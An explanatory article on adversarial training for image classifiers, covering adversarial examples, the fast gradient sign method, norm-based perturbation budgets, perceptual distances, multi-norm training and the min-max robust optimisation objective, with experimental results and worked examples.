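# Adversarial training: the min-max objective and the zero-sum game between classifier and attacker

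## What adversarial examples are and what training on them adds

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning classifier harder to fool. An attack algorithm slightly alters the training inputs to make the classifier misclassify them, and the classifier then learns from the altered inputs with their correct labels. The US standards agency NIST (2025) lists the method among the most promising defences, but adds that it reduces accuracy somewhat. Researchers usually describe it as a contest between an attacker, who picks the change to each input, and a defender, who picks the classifier's parameters. The name is also used in work on generative adversarial networks, which train two networks against each other to produce realistic data. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) points out that this is a different technique.

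### How a classifier learns

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns a probability for each possible label. Its prediction is the label with the highest probability. Its parameters, written θ, are the numbers that training adjusts. A large neural network has millions of them or more.

Training usually measures how wrong a prediction is with cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, showing how fast the loss rises or falls as that parameter changes. Stochastic gradient descent takes a small random batch of training examples, computes the gradient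 on it, and moves every parameter a short step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this with new batches many thousands of times.

An attacker can also hold the parameters fixed and take the gradient of the loss with respect to the input pixels. This gradient shows which pixels to brighten and which to darken to increase the loss. Most attacks on image classifiers start from this gradient.

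### Adversarial examples and the attacker who makes them

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly and on purpose so that a classifier mislabels it. The change is called the perturbation. In the best-known illustration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took a photograph that the image network GoogLeNet correctly labelled a panda and shifted its pixel values by 0.007, which matches the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The photograph looked the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it a gibbon with high confidence.

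This literature usually assumes an attacker who knows a lot about the classifier but has limited access to it. *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) describes the common assumptions that the attacker acts only after training has finished and can change the inputs but not the classifier or its training data. A white-box attacker also knows everything about the classifier, including its parameters, so it can compute the gradients described above. A black-box attacker sees only the outputs.

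Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but NIST recommends studying white-box attacks to test a system against the worst case. Adversarial training also uses them for a practical reason. The defender attacks their own classifier during training, so they already have its parameters and have no reason to train against a weaker attack.

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it still gets right under a stated attack, with a stated limit on the size of the perturbation. Robust accuracy can't be interpreted without those two details, since a weak attack or a tiny limit will make almost any classifier look robust.

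### The costly version of 2013

People were evading classifiers long before deep learning. Spammers added characters to their emails to get past filters, and in 2004 Dalvi and colleagues analysed the problem as a game between an adversary and a spam classifier. In 2013 two groups, one led by Biggio and the other by Szegedy and Zaremba, independently used optimisation to find inputs that fool neural networks. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and also tried training on them.

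Their attack looked for the smallest perturbation r that would make the classifier give an image x a chosen wrong label, with every pixel of x + r staying between 0 and 1. Because solving this exactly is hard, they instead minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss measured against the wrong label, using a general-purpose optimiser called L-BFGS. They didn't know the right weight on the size of r in advance, so they searched over different values until the classifier gave the chosen label. Finding one adversarial example therefore took a series of optimisation runs, each with many steps.

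The attack worked on every network in the study. On MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, a network with two hidden layers of 100 units made no errors on its training images, but got all of them wrong after the attack changed them by an average of about 0.06 per pixel. Random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which is a larger change, caused no errors in the same network, and noise of 0.3 caused only 5%, so the direction of the change mattered more than its size.

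Adversarial examples made for one network can also fool another trained on different data. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the MNIST training set. Test images altered to fool the first network also fooled the second 5.9% of the time, and 43% of the time when the perturbations were enlarged to 0.1. Gaussian noise of that size produced an error rate under 3%. If different networks fail on the same inputs, training on those inputs might teach a network something generally useful. The team tried this next by keeping a pool of adversarial examples, continually replacing part of it with new ones, and mixing the pool into the original training set.

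The network reached a test error below 1.2%. A network of the same size got 1.6% with weight decay alone (a penalty on large parameters) and around 1.3% with carefully applied dropout, which switches off random units during training. These errors are on clean images, so they show that the network read digits better but don't measure how hard it had become to attack. Oddly, the gains appeared only when the team also perturbed the outputs of the network's layers, and perturbing the higher layers seemed to help more than perturbing the input.

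Goodfellow and colleagues could not confirm this a year later. In their networks, the hidden units had no upper limit on their outputs, and training drove those outputs so high that a perturbation of fixed size no longer mattered. They concluded that perturbing the input was usually better than perturbing the hidden units.

### Making the attack cheap

The larger obstacle was the amount of computation. The attack has to run repeatedly during training, because the examples become outdated as the parameters change. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that L-BFGS made this impractical for extensive experiments. They replaced it with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input once and moves every pixel by the same amount in whichever direction raises the loss. FGSM doesn't look for the smallest perturbation that works, but that hardly matters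 for training, where the defender needs a steady supply of inputs that the current classifier gets wrong.

Such a crude step succeeds because small changes to many pixels add up. A linear unit multiplies each pixel by a weight and sums the results. If w is the list of weights and η the perturbation, the sum changes by the dot product w·η, which is each weight times the change in its pixel, added together. An attacker who may change each pixel by at most ε adds ε where the weight is positive and subtracts ε where it is negative, so every term increases the sum. With n pixels and weights of average magnitude m, the sum rises by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

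Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave enough like this linear unit for the same attack to work on them. The attack only needs the loss to be roughly linear close to the input. Linearity may not be the whole cause of adversarial examples, and Wiyatno and colleagues still described the cause as an open question in 2019.

### How it differs from ordinary data augmentation

Data augmentation was already in use by 2013. It adds shifted or otherwise deformed copies of training images and keeps their labels, so that the classifier trains on more of the variety it will meet in use. Adversarial training is superficially similar, and one could fairly call it a kind of augmentation.

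Adversarial training differs from data augmentation in the inputs it uses. Augmentation uses changes expected to occur in the test data. An adversarial perturbation is very unlikely to occur naturally, since a camera would have to produce a pattern that lines up with the gradient of one particular network, but it is useful because it exposes an error the classifier currently makes. Szegedy and colleagues compared this with hard-negative mining, a practice in computer vision of finding the training examples that a model gets wrong and giving them more weight in the next round.

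In adversarial training, the perturbations change as the network learns, whereas ordinary deformations come from the same distribution throughout training. Each parameter update changes the gradients, and the attack computes new perturbations against the updated network. Training on a fixed set of adversarial examples made at the start would be much less effective, because the network could learn to classify those images correctly and still be fooled by new perturbations.

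Both methods copy the label from the original input, which in adversarial training assumes that the perturbation leaves the true class unchanged. Goodfellow and colleagues likened adversarial training to active learning, in which a human labels new points that the model selects, except that a simple rule replaces the human and copies the label from the nearest known point. They had a decent argument that the assumption holds for MNIST when no pixel changes by more than 0.25. Nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink (1) or blank (0), so ink stays at 0.75 or above and blank at 0.25 or below, and people can still read the digit. If pixels could change by 0.5, the attacker could turn the whole image a uniform grey, and training the classifier to label that image a 7 would teach it nothing useful.

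### The 2014 experiment on MNIST

Goodfellow and colleagues used this fast attack to train maxout networks on MNIST. (A maxout unit computes several weighted sums of its inputs and outputs the largest.) They set ε to 0.25 on the 0 to 1 pixel scale and gave clean and attacked images equal weight in the loss. For comparison, they trained similar networks with random noise in place of the attack. One control added +0.25 or −0.25 to each pixel at random, and the other drew each pixel's change uniformly from between those values.

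| Training | Error on FGSM-attacked test images |
|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 89.4% |
| Random ±0.25 on each pixel | 86.2% |
| Uniform noise between −0.25 and 0.25 | 90.4% |
| Adversarial training with FGSM | 17.9% |

Adversarial training raised the network's robust accuracy against this attack from 10.6% to 82.1%. The noise had almost no effect, and with the uniform version accuracy was a percentage point lower than with no defence.

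The controls show that training on arbitrary disturbances of up to 0.25 per pixel isn't enough to make the network robust. Random noise with a mean of zero raises some terms of w·η and lowers others, so its expected dot product with any fixed direction is zero. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If all the weights had the same magnitude m, random changes of ±ε would typically shift the sum by about 28εm, because 28 is the square root of 784, while the attacker's aligned changes would shift it by 784εm. To come close to that, noise would have to match the sign of nearly every weight by chance. Training on noise therefore almost never gives the network a hard input, and some of the noisy images are easier to classify than the originals.

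Other standard remedies did no better. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks still misclassified 91.1% of images when the attack targeted the whole ensemble. Penalising large weights in the first layer either stopped the network from fitting its training data or, when the penalty was weaker, did not help.

Adversarial training slightly improved accuracy on clean data, cutting the test error of a maxout network with dropout from 0.94% to 0.84%. When the layers were widened from 240 units to 1,600, the network overfitted a little without adversarial training and its error was 1.14%. With adversarial training, the larger network's error averaged 0.782% over five training runs. That was the lowest error then reported for networks that ignore the spatial layout of the pixels, though it was statistically level with an earlier 0.79%. The same gain should not be expected elsewhere, since NIST now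 lists lost accuracy among the method's limitations.

The adversarially trained network was still highly confident in its remaining mistakes. When it mislabelled an attacked image, its average confidence in the wrong answer was 81.4%, compared with 97.6% for the undefended network. Discarding low-confidence predictions would not have caught many of these mistakes.

There is also some reason to doubt the 17.9% error rate. When Goodfellow and colleagues tested the defended network on adversarial examples made for the undefended one, the error rate was 19.6%. A white-box attacker can always copy a less informed attacker, so a full-strength white-box attack should do at least as well as borrowed examples. The lower error rate under the white-box attack suggests that its single gradient step missed perturbations that would have worked. Later research supports this. According to Wiyatno and colleagues,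 networks trained this way relied on gradient masking, in which the gradient near an input stops pointing towards the most damaging perturbations. A one-step attack then fails, but a better search can still find damaging perturbations within the allowed range.

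## The limits placed on the perturbation

An attacker with no limits could defeat any classifier by replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. The classifier would correctly answer "dog", but this would count as an error because the image would still be labelled "cat". Training on such pairs would teach the classifier wrong labels.

Adversarial training confines the attacker to a perturbation set, which contains every change allowed to a given input. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues wanted this set to capture which images look alike to a person. Nobody has an exact formula for that, so they and most other researchers use a norm, which measures the size of a perturbation as a single number. The attacker may choose any perturbation whose size is at most the budget, ε. The images this allows form what mathematicians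 call a ball around the original, though under some norms it has corners.

### Four norms

From here on, δ stands for the perturbation and δᵢ for the change in the i-th number in the image. A greyscale image has one number per pixel, and a colour image has three, for red, green and blue.

| Norm | How it measures δ | What a small budget permits on an image |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | The largest change to any one number | A faint change to every pixel at once |
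| ℓ2 | The square root of the sum of the squared changes (ordinary straight-line distance) | A very faint change everywhere, or a stronger one in a small area |
| ℓ1 | The sum of the changes, ignoring their signs | A fixed total of change, spread out or concentrated |
| ℓ0 | How many numbers changed | Any change at all to a few pixels |

The ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms come from one formula, (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), with p = 1, p = 2 and the limit as p goes to infinity. ℓ0 counts the nonzero changes and is not strictly a norm, since doubling every change leaves it the same. If an attack changes two pixels of a greyscale image, one by +0.3 and the other by −0.4, the perturbation measures 2 in ℓ0, 0.7 in ℓ1, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 0.4 in ℓ∞.

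Most work on adversarial training uses the ℓ∞ norm. Goodfellow and colleagues originally justified it by noting that digital sensors round away any change smaller than one brightness step. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls this choice "reasonable but arbitrary", because people also notice how many pixels have changed.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, gave a reason for preferring ℓ∞ to ℓ2 that has more to do with labels. He looked for the closest pairs of MNIST digits from different classes, leaving out the 1s because many look like 7s. The closest pair in ℓ1, a 7 and a 9, were 3.21 apart in ℓ2. Changing all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.25 leaves it readable but produces an ℓ2 distance of 7. An ℓ2 budget large enough to allow that noise would also let the attacker turn the 7 into the 9. In ℓ∞ the noise measures 0.25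 and the two digits are 0.996 apart, so a budget between those values allows the noise but not the change from 7 to 9. Goodfellow granted that ℓ0 and ℓ1 can do better than ℓ∞ on other examples.

### Projection back into the ball

Attacks that take several gradient steps can push the perturbation outside the ball, so they use projection to move it to the nearest allowed perturbation. In ℓ∞, projection sets every coordinate above ε to ε and every coordinate below −ε to −ε, and leaves the rest unchanged. In ℓ2, it multiplies any perturbation δ longer than ε by ε/‖δ‖₂, where ‖δ‖₂ is the length of δ. This shortens the perturbation to length ε and keeps its direction. For example, if ε is 0.5 and the perturbation has length 2, projection divides every coordinate by four.

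The perturbed image must also be valid, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.98, the ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 (about 0.031), and the attack computes an increase of 0.05. Clipping to the budget reduces the increase to 0.031, which gives 1.011, and clipping to the valid range then lowers the pixel to 1. The second clip keeps the image in the ℓ∞ ball because the original pixel was already valid, so clipping can only move the altered pixel back towards it.

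For ℓ∞, the two clips together give the nearest allowed image. For ℓ2, scaling and then clipping gives an allowed image, but it may not be the nearest. *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) derives exact solutions that respect both limits for ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2.

### The usual budgets

On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, or 8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale of pixel values. The common ℓ2 budget is 0.5, though some researchers use 1. Wang and colleagues used an ℓ1 budget of 12. On MNIST, they used budgets of 0.3 in ℓ∞, 2 in ℓ2 and 10 in ℓ1. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the standard ℓ∞ budget is 4/255.

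Limits in different norms are hard to compare directly. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three values each, or 3,072 values. An attacker who changes every value by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74. This is three and a half times the ℓ2 limit of 0.5, so the ℓ∞ attacker can reach images that the ℓ2 attacker can't. But the ℓ2 attacker can change a single value by 0.5, about sixteen times as much as the ℓ∞ attacker can. Neither ball contains the other, so robustness in one norm guarantees little robustness in the other.

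A budget can also be too large to make sense. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, for example, lets an attacker turn any image uniformly grey. The classifier has to give that grey image one label, and the attacker can submit it in place of every test image. With ten equally common classes, no classifier can have robust accuracy above 10% under this budget.

Smaller budgets can also make robustness impossible for some pairs of images. If two images of different classes differ by at most 2ε in every value, the image halfway between them lies in the ε-ball around each, so no classifier can be robust on both.

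### One fixed budget or a random one

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found that a network trained on ImageNet with a fixed ε became robust only at that value. They recommended drawing a new ε at random for each training example. They got their best results from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 8, truncated so that ε lay between 0 and 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, which makes small values of ε more common than large ones.

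The need for the remedy is odd, because the ball for ε = 16 contains the ball for ε = 8, so a network that resisted every perturbation up to 16 would also resist the smaller ones. The likely explanation is the training attack, which took a single step and moved every pixel by exactly ε. With a fixed budget, the network was trained on clean images and images at the corners of the ball, but none in between.

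Drawing ε at random during training produced a network that handled a range of perturbation sizes. Against one-step attacks, its accuracy stayed between 73.5% and 74.5% for budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16, compared with 77.6% on clean images. When Kurakin and colleagues ran the same kind of attack in many small steps, accuracy fell to 29.1% at a budget of 2 and to 1.5% at 16, barely better than an undefended network. Varying the budget therefore didn't make up for a weak search among the perturbations each budget allowed.

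### Images that look the same but measure far apart

A norm ball is an imperfect stand-in for "looks the same", because images that look the same can be far apart in the norm, and images that are close in the norm can look different.

Most people wouldn't notice if a white vertical line one pixel wide moved one pixel to the right in a black image 28 pixels high. But the move turns 28 pixels from white to black and another 28 from black to white, so the change measures 56 in ℓ0, about 7.5 in ℓ2 and 1 in ℓ∞, which is the largest ℓ∞ value possible. These norms compare each pixel only with the pixel in the same position, so moving any sharp edge produces a large number.

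A slight shift and rotation can move a photograph a large ℓp distance without changing what people recognize in it. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, measured two CIFAR-10 images, a dog and a horse, that earlier researchers had slightly shifted and rotated. People would still see a dog and a horse, but a classifier took the dog for a cat and the horse for a truck. The changes measured at least 15.83 in ℓ2, more than thirty times the common budget, and at least 0.87 in ℓ∞.

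Training inside a norm ball therefore includes no such changes. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) points out that small rotations and translations still fool classifiers hardened against ℓ∞ attacks. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) tested a CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255. The network kept 49.0% accuracy under those attacks but only 4.8% under an attack that slightly bends the image.

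### Small changes that alter the true class

Sharif and colleagues also tested whether an image can stay close to the original and still mislead people, by having 399 participants label images online. Some participants saw unaltered images, some saw ordinary adversarial examples, and some saw images designed to mislead both people and the classifier while staying as close to the originals as the ordinary adversarial examples.

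| Images and approximate size of the change | Unaltered | Ordinary adversarial examples | Designed to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ0 of 4–5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

*Share of participants' labels that matched the original label.*

The MNIST result is the most convincing. A member of the team edited the digits by hand, and participants were confident in their new answers, so the edits had turned one digit into another. In the CIFAR-10 studies, participants became much less confident, so many of those images were probably confusing rather than clear pictures of something else. The ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 was also over three times the usual 8/255, and the ℓ2 budget of 6 was twelve times the usual 0.5. Sharif and colleagues conceded that people might be impossible to fool at lower thresholds.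 Their study shows that a small norm alone doesn't guarantee an unchanged class, but not that 8/255 is too large.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied perturbations that change an input's true class but leave the classifier's prediction the same. They call the results invariance-based adversarial examples, the reverse of ordinary ones, in which only the prediction changes. If a 3 can be turned into a 5 within the ball of allowed perturbations, a classifier trained to give the same prediction throughout the ball will still classify the 5 as a 3.

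To make these images, the researchers searched the training digits of other classes, slightly rotating and shifting them, for the closest match to an MNIST digit. They then moved the original digit towards that match as far as the budget allowed. Forty people labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, which is standard for MNIST, 21 of 100 automatically made images changed class. At 0.4, 37 of 100 did, along with 88% of a set that one of the researchers drew by hand.

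Adversarially trained networks did worse than undefended ones on the images that had changed class. At a perturbation limit of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with the new human labels 33% of the time, and a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks never did. These percentages come from few images, but in a series of networks trained with different budgets, agreement with the human labels fell as the budget rose. Even networks trained at budgets below 0.1 did worse than the undefended one.

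Their most striking case involved a certified defence, one with a mathematical proof that 87% of MNIST test images would keep their correct label under any ℓ∞ change up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically made images, the classifier matched the original labels 96% of the time, which was consistent with the proof, but it matched the labels people gave the altered images only 63% of the time. On the hand-drawn images, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof was sound, but it guaranteed the original label even for images that had become different digits, where that label was now wrong.

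Tramèr and colleagues argue that no single budget ε avoids both kinds of failure. Each image has a smallest perturbation that changes its true class. If ε is larger than that perturbation, the defender trains the classifier to ignore a real difference. If ε is smaller, the classifier may still fail on changes that exceed ε in the norm but would not change how a person classifies the image, such as a shifted line. A distance that always put images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would solve this, but constructing one is as hard as classification itself, because anyone who had it could classify every image perfectly by finding the nearest labelled example.

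A network can learn to ignore differences that matter without losing accuracy on the MNIST test set, because MNIST contains only tidy, centred digits and the ambiguous images between two classes never appear in training or testing. The network can then rely on crude cues such as the number of bright pixels, which is fairly good evidence of an 8 in MNIST and remains so after an ℓ∞ change of 0.4, although it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Rotating and shifting the training images made such cues harder to fit and brought the networks closer to human judgement, but at large perturbation budgets they still did worse than an undefended network.

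Most of this evidence concerns MNIST, where researchers can train classifiers to withstand large perturbations. For photographs, Tramèr and colleagues give an example in which an ℓ2 change of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same ℓ2 size is invisible. They also cite work in which an ℓ∞ change of 16/255 makes a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, another ImageNet class. This second change is four times the standard ImageNet budget, so their warning applies more clearly to attempts to raise the budget than to the budgets now in use.

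### Replacing the norm with a perceptual distance

One response is to keep the ball but change the distance measure. Older formulas for visual similarity don't help much. Sharif and colleagues tried one called SSIM, on which identical images score 1. The slightly altered horse scored only 0.36, but two pictures of different animals scored 0.89.

Laidlaw and colleagues instead used a learned distance called LPIPS. It passes two images through a neural network, rescales the activations in each layer to a common size, and takes the ℓ2 distance between them. To compare LPIPS with human perception, they showed people pairs of images for one second each and asked whether the two were the same or different. Across seven kinds of attack at three strengths, the average LPIPS distance had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of people who saw a difference.

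They then ran adversarial training with an LPIPS ball in place of a norm ball. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network withstood all four of their comparison attacks (ℓ∞, ℓ2, bending and recolouring) on 27.8% of test images, although it had trained on none of them. Training on ℓ∞ alone gave 1.0%, and training directly on all four gave 21.4% at best and took four times as long. But the LPIPS-trained network was less accurate than the ℓ∞-trained one on clean images (71.6% versus 86.8%) and under ℓ∞ attacks alone (28.7% versus 49.0%).

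The LPIPS ball is also much harder to work with. Projection onto it has no simple formula, so the attack has to approximate it. In one version, the classifier being trained also measures the distance, so the perturbation set changes during training. The strongest LPIPS attack still cut the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 9.8%. The argument about perfect distances also applies to LPIPS, which matches human judgement better than ℓ2 does but will still have some balls that contain images of another class.

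### Training against several norms at once

Another response is to keep the norms but train against more than one of them. Tramer and Boneh (2019) proved that, in a simple statistical setting, robustness to one type of perturbation must come partly at the expense of robustness to another, and they found similar trade-offs on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, noted that the CIFAR-10 figures might be too high because Tramer and Boneh don't mention restarting their attacks from several random points.

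The defender has to decide how to combine the attacks. They can train on the average loss over all attack types, or on whichever attack gives the largest loss for each image. Wang and colleagues placed their method between the two. It gives attack type i a weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1. If Lᵢ is the loss that attack i achieves and K is the number of attack types, the attacker's side chooses the weights that maximise

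Σ wᵢLᵢ − (γ/2) Σ (wᵢ − 1/K)²,

while the classifier learns to make the result small. The second term is a penalty for moving away from equal weights. When γ is zero, all the weight goes to the largest loss, and when γ is very large, the weights become equal. With three attacks whose losses are 2, 1 and 1, and γ set to 3, the weights come out at about 0.56, 0.22 and 0.22. The hardest attack gets the most attention, and the classifier still practises on the others.

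Wang and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with budgets of 0.03 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. At each step of the attack, the method from Maini, Wong and Kolter picks the norm whose step raises the loss most.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under ℓ∞ attack | Accuracy under all three norms |
|---|---|---|---|
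| ℓ∞ only | 83.3% | 47.8% | 12.8% |
| ℓ2 only | 90.2% | 22.7% | 18.4% |
| ℓ1 only | 73.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Largest loss of the three | 81.0% | 39.2% | 30.8% |
| Average loss | 84.6% | 40.7% | 40.4% |
| Maini, Wong and Kolter | 81.1% | 44.4% | 44.1% |
| Adjustable weights | 81.5% | 46.9% | 46.2% |

The trade-off looks fairly mild here. Compared with ℓ∞ training, adjustable weights lowered accuracy by about one point against ℓ∞ attacks and nearly two points on clean inputs, but raised accuracy under all three norms from 12.8% to 46.2%. They beat the method from Maini, Wong and Kolter by only about two points. The best way to combine attacks also depends on the attacks. Averaging worked better here than taking the largest loss, but Laidlaw and colleagues found the reverse when their set included bending and recolouring.

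Adding norms doesn't help with the shifted line, which lies far outside all three balls. Defenders can only add the types of change they have thought of. The networks that Laidlaw and colleagues trained on four attack types at once had at most 1.1% accuracy against the strongest LPIPS attack.

### Norm balls as a minimum test

One can accept all these objections and still defend norm balls as a minimum requirement. A classifier that changes its answer when no pixel has moved by more than 8/255 has failed, whatever else it can do. The test is also precisely defined, so research groups can compare results, and a proof can cover every perturbation in the ball. Nobody can prove the same for "everything that looks the same". Mądry and colleagues left better measures of similarity to future work and described robustness against well-defined attackers as a stepping stone.

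Norm balls are easier to defend as a test of robustness than as a training target. The test works if the budget is small enough that no change within it alters the true class. On MNIST, a budget of 0.4 is too large to meet that condition, and a higher score can mean a worse classifier. Training changes the whole classifier, and on MNIST even small budgets made networks more likely to miss real differences between digits. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that trying to achieve general robustness by training for robustness inside norm balls may be futile.

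### Do robust classifiers categorise as people do?

A minimum test would still be reassuring if classifiers that do well on it also tended to categorize images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) checked this on ImageNet in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using two strong convolutional networks and two strong transformers, all adversarially trained with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255.

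They looked for images on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed. The image generator BigGAN produced candidates, and a search algorithm adjusted the generator's inputs until one classifier gave high probability to, say, "lion" and the other to "race car". They made three images for each combination of six classifier pairs and 56 ordered category pairs, for a total of 1,008. Sixty people then chose between the two categories for 168 images each, so each image received ten judgements.

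Each classifier matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the images made to target it, about the same as guessing. The majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Agreement with the classifiers stayed near 50% even on images where all ten people gave the same answer.

The average over the four classifiers had to be 50%, because the two targeted classifiers always disagree and there are only two options, so exactly one of them matches each human answer. But the design didn't force each of the four to score 50%. In a simulation where people's choices followed one classifier's predictions, that classifier scored 85.5% to 87.9%. In the experiment, none of the four was consistently the one that agreed with people.

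Images made to target other classifiers give a fairer estimate of the general gap between classifiers and people. Reznik and colleagues tested another 17 robust classifiers from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, that had not been used to make the images. On average, these agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Within this group, classifiers with higher robust accuracy did not agree detectably more often with participants.

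These results don't show that the classifiers failed at their training task, because the generated images did not have to lie within 4/255 of any photograph, and adversarial training gives no direct guidance about where the boundary between two categories should run outside the balls. The study also had no undefended classifiers for comparison, so it can't show whether adversarial training moved these networks towards human judgement or away from it. In an earlier experiment on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that Reznik and colleagues describe, people tended to side with the adversarially trained network when it disagreed with an ordinary one.

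## The min-max objective

Once the defender has chosen a perturbation set, they need a precise statement of what training should achieve inside it. Ordinary training tries to make the average loss small. Write L(θ, x, y) for the loss of a classifier with parameters θ on an input x whose correct label is y, and D for the distribution that the examples come from. The aim is then

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) ],

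where E is the average over examples drawn from D. Nobody has D itself, so in practice training uses the average over the training set.

This average counts the loss at x and ignores the images around it, so a classifier can do very well on it and still fail on a barely altered copy of every input. Mądry and colleagues changed the objective by letting the attacker alter each input before the defender computes the loss. With S for the perturbation set, it becomes

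min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. L(θ, x + δ, y) is the loss on a perturbed input that keeps its original label. In the inner maximisation, the attacker searches S separately for each example, with θ, x and y fixed, to find the δ with the highest loss. E averages these worst-case losses over the examples, and in the outer minimisation the defender searches for the θ that makes this average small.

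Suppose one classifier has an average loss of 0.05 on clean inputs and 3.0 under the worst perturbations, and another has 0.3 and 0.6. The first is better under the ordinary training objective, and the second is better under the min-max objective. Because the maximum is inside the minimum, the attacker responds to each candidate θ, so the defender gains nothing by blocking one perturbation if another in S does as much damage.

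### Where the formula came from

Mądry and colleagues traced this kind of formula to the statistician Abraham Wald, who in papers from 1939 onwards studied decision rules that minimise the maximum risk. The idea later grew into robust optimisation, which deals with problems whose data are known only roughly. The planner defines an uncertainty set, which contains all the values the data might take, and picks the solution whose worst result over that set is best. In adversarial training, the uncertainty set for each example is the ball around it.

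Goodfellow and colleagues had described their 2014 method as minimising the worst-case error under an adversary. In November 2015, two groups made this into a general training objective for neural networks. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015) derived it from robust optimisation in *Understanding Adversarial Training*. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015) wrote nearly the same formula in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, and noted that if L is the zero-one loss (1 for a wrong prediction, 0 for a right one), the objective is the error rate under attack. The zero-one loss has no useful gradient, so they trained with a smooth surrogate such as cross-entropy.

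Both groups summed over training examples, whereas Mądry and colleagues averaged over D, and both approximated the inner maximum with a single step. Huang and colleagues compared their version with Goodfellow's mixture of clean and attacked images. On MNIST, with an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, a small convolutional network trained with their version kept 96.3% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried, compared with 90.4% for the mixture. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.5, the gap was only 1.6 points. All of their attacks relied on the same linear approximation of the network.

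The 2017 formula was therefore not new. Mądry and colleagues changed the order of work by using it to specify the guarantee they wanted before looking for a training method that approached it. They treated every earlier attack as an approximate way to solve the inner problem, and argued that projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small steps, solves it well enough for training.

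### A classifier for which the exact answer is known

For a linear classifier, nobody needs to search for the worst perturbation. Take logistic regression with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. The classifier computes w·x + b, where w is its list of weights and b a constant, and predicts +1 if the result is positive. The margin is y(w·x + b), which is positive when the prediction is right and grows as the classifier becomes more confident in the right answer. The cross-entropy loss is

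ln(1 + exp(−margin)),

so the attacker raises the loss by lowering the margin.

A perturbation δ changes the margin by y(w·δ). The most damaging ℓ∞ perturbation again changes every coordinate by the full ε, here by setting δᵢ to −yε times the sign of wᵢ. This cuts the margin by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the ℓ1 norm of the weights, and the inner maximum is

ln(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))).

Let w = (2, −1), b = 0, x = (0.5, 0.2) and y = +1. The clean margin is 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8. With ε = 0.2, the worst perturbation is (−0.2, +0.2), which moves the input to (0.3, 0.4) and reduces the margin by ε‖w‖₁ = 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, to 0.2. With ε = 0.3, the input moves to (0.2, 0.5), the margin falls to −0.1, and the classifier misclassifies the input. The loss rises from 0.371 on the clean input to 0.598 at ε = 0.2 and 0.744 at ε = 0.3.

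FGSM computes exactly this worst perturbation, so it is the strongest attack on logistic regression as well as a fast one. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a logistic regression model that told MNIST 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. With a budget of 0.25, the attack raised the error rate to 99%.

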